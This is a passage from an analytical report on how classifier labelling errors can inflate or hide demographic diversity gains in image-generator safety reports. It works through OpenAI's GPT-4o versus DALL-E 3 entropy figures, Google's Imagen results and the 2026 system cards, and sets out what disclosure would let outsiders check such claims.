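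The number of images does not affect whether any particular one is illegal. A prosecutor would need evidence about that image and, if it shows a real person, about that person's age. Scale is more relevant to the European Union's rules for large platforms, which require them to assess and reduce systemic risks. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* notes that the European Commission ordered X to retain data about Grok, which could help to show whether its safeguards were adequate. Even under these rules, the difference between 19,000 and 28,000 images seems unlikely to change that judgement.

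Changes over time may be more useful to a regulator than the total. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. If the researchers used the same model and the same question throughout, labelling errors could hardly explain so large a drop. But the figure covers only what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics also found that Grok's website and app could still produce images that were far more explicit, and by 19 January it had reported to the French authorities some that seemed to show minors.

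## Demographic evaluations in developers' safety reports

Developers also use automatic labels to show that a new image generator is less biased than the one it replaces. They publish the results in system cards or model cards, which describe a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. OpenAI's March 2025 comparison reports a rise in racial diversity too large for labelling errors to explain, and a smaller rise in gender diversity that readers can't check properly. Four cards that OpenAI and Google published for image models in 2026 contain no demographic evaluation, though either company may have run one without publishing it.

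### OpenAI's comparison with DALL-E 3

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers 4o image generation, the successor to DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave both generators prompts that didn't specify demographics. Some prompts described one person, such as "a doctor", and others described a group, such as three construction workers. Software then labelled the gender, race and skin tone of the people in the images.

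OpenAI published three results for each attribute. The first is the share of people with each label. The second is the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, which is the percentage of prompts whose 20 images did not all receive the same label ("mixed prompts" in the table below). The third is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the labels are spread, here from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all equally common).

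| Result | DALL-E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL-E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Labelled white | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Labelled Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| Labelled light-skinned | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Mixed prompts, gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Mixed prompts, race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Mixed prompts, skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
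| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

OpenAI concluded that 4o was less biased than DALL-E 3 on every metric, but acknowledged that 4o still produced mostly men and mostly white people. It also tested prompts with only one expected answer, such as "the founding fathers". The classifier's labels matched the expected attributes 97% of the time for 4o and 92% for DALL-E 3. Even a perfect generator would score below 100% if the classifier made mistakes, so some of 4o's 3% of mismatches may be labelling errors.

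OpenAI's addendum describes the evaluation as automated and cites FairFace beside the race results and the Monk scale beside the skin-tone results. The seven racial categories come from FairFace, but a different model may have assigned them, because any vision-language model could use the same list. OpenAI doesn't specify which Monk shades count as light, how many prompts it used or how accurate the labels were. DALL-E 3's gender shares for groups add up to only 96%, too large a gap for rounding to explain. If the missing 4% were women, 4o's gain for groups would be five percentage points instead of nine.

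OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reported that the people DALL-E 3 drew by default were disproportionately white, young and female. Labelling errors need not explain the later figure of 86% male, because the System Card's description was based on pictures that early users had requested, and OpenAI then changed how ChatGPT rewrote vague requests before passing them to DALL-E 3.

OpenAI calculated the bias scores in its 2023 card from those rewritten prompts, not from the pictures. The released version scored 64.0, compared with 60.8 before tuning and 77.1 for the best version OpenAI tried. Scoring text avoids the errors of face classifiers but misses pictures that depart from their prompts.

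### Shannon entropy and mislabelled images

If *p*ᵢ is the share of images with label *i*, the Shannon entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

measured in bits. It is higher when the next label is harder to predict. Two equally common labels give 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. Seven labels can give up to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, so OpenAI presumably divided its race figures by that maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1.

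OpenAI evidently calculated entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. A split of 86% to 14% has an entropy of 0.58, far above the 0.17 that OpenAI published for DALL-E 3. The average can be as low as 0.17 only if many of the women came from prompts that produced mostly women.

Mislabelled images can look like diversity. Suppose that every image shows a man and the classifier labels 5% of them as women. The true entropy is 0, but the measured entropy is

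−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

The effect is largest for generators with the most lopsided output, because a rare label adds a lot to entropy relative to its frequency. The next table assumes that the classifier mislabels 5% of women and 5% of men.

| True share of women | Measured share | True entropy | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0 | 0.29 |
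| 5% | 9.5% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 23% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

These figures are for very large samples. With 20 images per prompt, the average for an all-male generator would be about 0.24, because just over a third of the sets would contain no mistakes.

One-sided errors can lower entropy instead. If 20% of the people are women and the classifier labels 30% of them as men but never mislabels a man, the measured share of women is 14% and the entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.58.

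### False and hidden improvements

Two versions of a generator can differ in measured entropy even if they draw the same mix of people. Suppose both draw only men, but the classifier mislabels 1% of the old version's men and 5% of the new version's. Measured entropy then rises from 0.08 to 0.29, a false improvement like the one described earlier for measured shares.

An increase in the classifier's accuracy can hide a real improvement in gender balance. If the old version draws only men and the classifier mislabels 5% of them as women, the entropy is 0.29. If the new version draws 5% women and its faces are so clear that the classifier makes no mistakes, the entropy is still 0.29.

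Constant error rates are less harmful, but they still distort entropy. In the table above, going from no women to 5% women raises the measured entropy by little more than half the true amount. If a classifier labels 20% of women as men but makes no errors on men, a generator that produces 50% women is measured at 40%, with an entropy of 0.97. A generator that produces 60% women is measured at 48%, with an entropy of almost exactly 1, so it appears more balanced.

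The count of mixed prompts is even more sensitive, because one wrong label in 20 is enough to make a uniform set look mixed. If a classifier mislabels a share *e* of the images at random, the proportion of uniform sets that look mixed is approximately

1 − (1 − *e*)²⁰.

This is 18% for an error rate of 1%, 33% for 2% and 64% for 5%.

For gender, a classifier error rate of 2.1% would be enough to produce all of DALL-E 3's mixed prompts, and 3.0% would produce all of 4o's. A drop of less than one percentage point in the classifier's accuracy could therefore account for the whole rise in the share of mixed prompts from 35% to 46%. But the entropy figures suggest that random classifier errors weren't the only cause. Average entropy divided by the share of mixed prompts indicates that a typical mixed set had about two people of the less common gender for DALL-E 3 and about three for 4o, whereas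 random errors at these rates would mostly produce sets with only one.

The fall in the male share from 86% to 79% is also hard to explain by random errors. The classifier would have had to mislabel an additional 8% of the men in 4o's images as women. If those errors were spread evenly, about four in five all-male prompts would look mixed, far more than is consistent with OpenAI's results. The classifier could instead have mislabeled a third of DALL-E 3's women as men and none of 4o's, but that seems unlikely too. Errors concentrated in a few prompts, such as those for surgeons in masks, remain a possible explanation. 4o probably draws more women than DALL-E 3, but how many more is uncertain.

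The racial change is much easier to believe. Labelling errors could hardly account for the rise in the share of people labelled Black, from 0% for DALL-E 3 to 19% for 4o, because the classifier would have to mislabel nearly a fifth of the people in 4o's images as Black or miss almost every Black person in DALL-E 3's. Errors could plausibly account for DALL-E 3's mixed prompts, since random mistakes on 3.6% of white faces would be enough to make 52% of prompts appear mixed, the full share observed.

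OpenAI also writes that "the vast majority of prompts" produced a diverse set of skin tones with both generators. This claim is weak for DALL-E 3, because 90% of the people in its images were labelled light, 10% medium and none dark. If the classifier had mislabelled 4.6% of light faces as medium, that error alone would have made 61% of prompts look mixed, and skin-tone classifiers often make larger errors.

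### Google's figures for Imagen 3

Google used a similar measure in *Imagen 3* (2024), its report on an earlier image generator. Classifiers labelled perceived age, gender and skin tone in images generated from generic prompts for people. Age had two categories, divided at 30, and skin tone had four bands: Monk shades 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10. Google reported the percentage of prompts for which all the images fell into the same category, so a lower percentage is better.

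| Attribute | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.00% | 15.48% |
| Skin tone | 25.89% | 19.66% |
| Age | 36.16% | 25.94% |

The gender result is fairly robust. If each prompt had 20 images and the classifier made no mistakes on Imagen 2, it would need to mislabel 5.7% of the people in Imagen 3's uniform sets to account for the whole improvement. Such an error rate is possible, but there is no obvious reason for it to appear only with Imagen 3.

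An additional error rate of 1.4% would be enough for skin tone. The classifier's error rate could easily differ by that much between two generators whose images are lit differently, especially near the boundary between shades 3 and 4, where even human annotators often disagree.

These figures also can't show whether Imagen 2 was more diverse in skin tone than in gender. A less accurate classifier finds fewer uniform sets, so the lower figure for skin tone may partly reflect less accurate labels. Google's and OpenAI's percentages are comparable only if both companies used the same number of images per prompt. If women appeared in 2% of a generator's images for every prompt, it would produce a mixed set 33% of the time with 20 images per prompt and 87% of the time with 100.

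### The reports from 2026

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, contains no demographic results. Its evaluations cover images that break OpenAI's rules, such as sexual or violent ones. An automated grader judged each image ten times and OpenAI used the consensus, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. In standard mode, the grader classified 685 of 3,112 images as breaking the rules, and the safety filters caught 658 of those.

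OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) has no demographic results either, but its treatment of uncertainty is more careful than that of the 2025 demographic comparison, which has no significance test. OpenAI tested whether differences from Images 2.0 were statistically significant and warned that the automated labels may contain errors. The share of test prompts that led to an unsafe image reaching the user fell from 1.64% to 1.09% for the main model, a difference that OpenAI reported was not significant.

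Google's recent model cards focus on image quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) give scores based on human preferences, each with a margin of error. Both mention an automated measure of style diversity in non-photographic images, but neither reports the gender, race, age or skin tone of generated people. They describe safety evaluations only in general terms and refer readers to the cards of the underlying language models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a later card for the image model Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026, so the two earlier cards may not reflect Google's current practice.

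### Information needed to check a claim

A reader needs four things to judge whether a new version is really more diverse:

- The classifier and its version. For a vision-language model, this includes the exact question and the list of answers.
- Per-class accuracy on each generator's own images, not only on photographs.
- The number of images discarded, with the reasons, for each generator. This should include prompts that produced no image.
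- Intervals that include labelling error as well as chance. Correction methods such as Rogan-Gladen can provide them for shares. Entropy is harder to correct, because a set of 20 images is too small for a reliable correction to each prompt.

Calculating even a margin of error that reflects only chance requires the number of prompts. The 11-point rise in OpenAI's mixed prompts for gender would have a margin of about 14 points with 100 prompts per generator and about 4 points with 1,000. Using the same prompts for both generators could narrow these margins.

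OpenAI has published some of this information for other evaluations:

| Evaluation | Labelling model | Accuracy of the labels | Images left out | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, 4o | not named | not given | mentioned but not counted | not given |
| Detecting children, 4o | OpenAI's own classifier | precision and recall | not given | not given |
| Rule-breaking images, Images 2.0 | unnamed grader | not given | not given | counts, but no intervals |
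| Rule-breaking images, Images 2.5 | unnamed automated labels | not given, but a warning about errors | none; results cover every prompt | significance tests without labelling error |

OpenAI doesn't report how often ChatGPT answered a prompt without asking DALL-E 3 for a picture (first row). It rescaled the remaining results to 100%. If prompts about certain people were less likely to produce a picture, rescaling would not remove the resulting bias.

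Outsiders can calculate how much OpenAI's child classifier would overcount children only because OpenAI published its accuracy. The classifier checks whether uploaded photographs show minors, and OpenAI deliberately tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test, it recognised 97% of 1,113 images of children, and 80% of the images it labelled "child" were correct. This tuning is sensible for blocking edits, but it would have raised a count of the children in the test from 1,113 to about 1,350.

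Academic researchers have shown that fuller disclosure can be short. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) studies how image generators change people's appearance when editing portraits. It names its two labelling models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, which independently scored changes in skin tone, race, gender and age from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the scores as evidence about groups rather than definitive labels for individuals, and checked the main patterns against human annotations.

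### The case for brief disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep this part of a safety report short. A system card must cover many risks, and most readers won't study a table of classifier errors. OpenAI presents entropy as a rough indication of direction and writes that its data does not imply a single correct balance. More detail would probably not alter the conclusion about a change as large as the one in the share of Black people. A developer may also want to keep its test prompts private so that they don't end up in training data. Rough figures are more useful than none, and strict requirements could discourage developers from publishing anything.

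Most of the missing information would take up little space. Naming the classifier takes a sentence, and reporting its accuracy for two genders and two generators takes four numbers. Most of the work is in hand-labelling a few hundred images of each gender from each generator. A quicker, partial check is to examine only the images with the less common label in each mixed set. In OpenAI's gender results for individuals, those would be roughly 4% of DALL-E 3's images and 7% of 4o's. This would show how many prompts look mixed because of classifier mistakes, though it would miss women mislabelled as men in otherwise all-male sets.

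Brief reports are also hard to reconcile with outside audits. Jin and colleagues found DALL-E 3 the best of their generators on gender balance, while OpenAI found that 86% of the individuals DALL-E 3 depicted were male. Both results could be right, because the other generators may have been worse and the two evaluations used different prompts.

The disagreement about race is larger. OpenAI reported that 67% of 4o's individuals were white and 19% Black. In Balestri's audit of the later GPT Image 1.5, both the race labels and the colour measurements indicated very few dark-skinned people, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. The newer generator may be less diverse, or Balestri's four very short prompts may produce less variety than OpenAI's. If OpenAI had published its prompts and named its labelling model, Balestri could have repeated the 2025 evaluation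 on the newer generator to find out.
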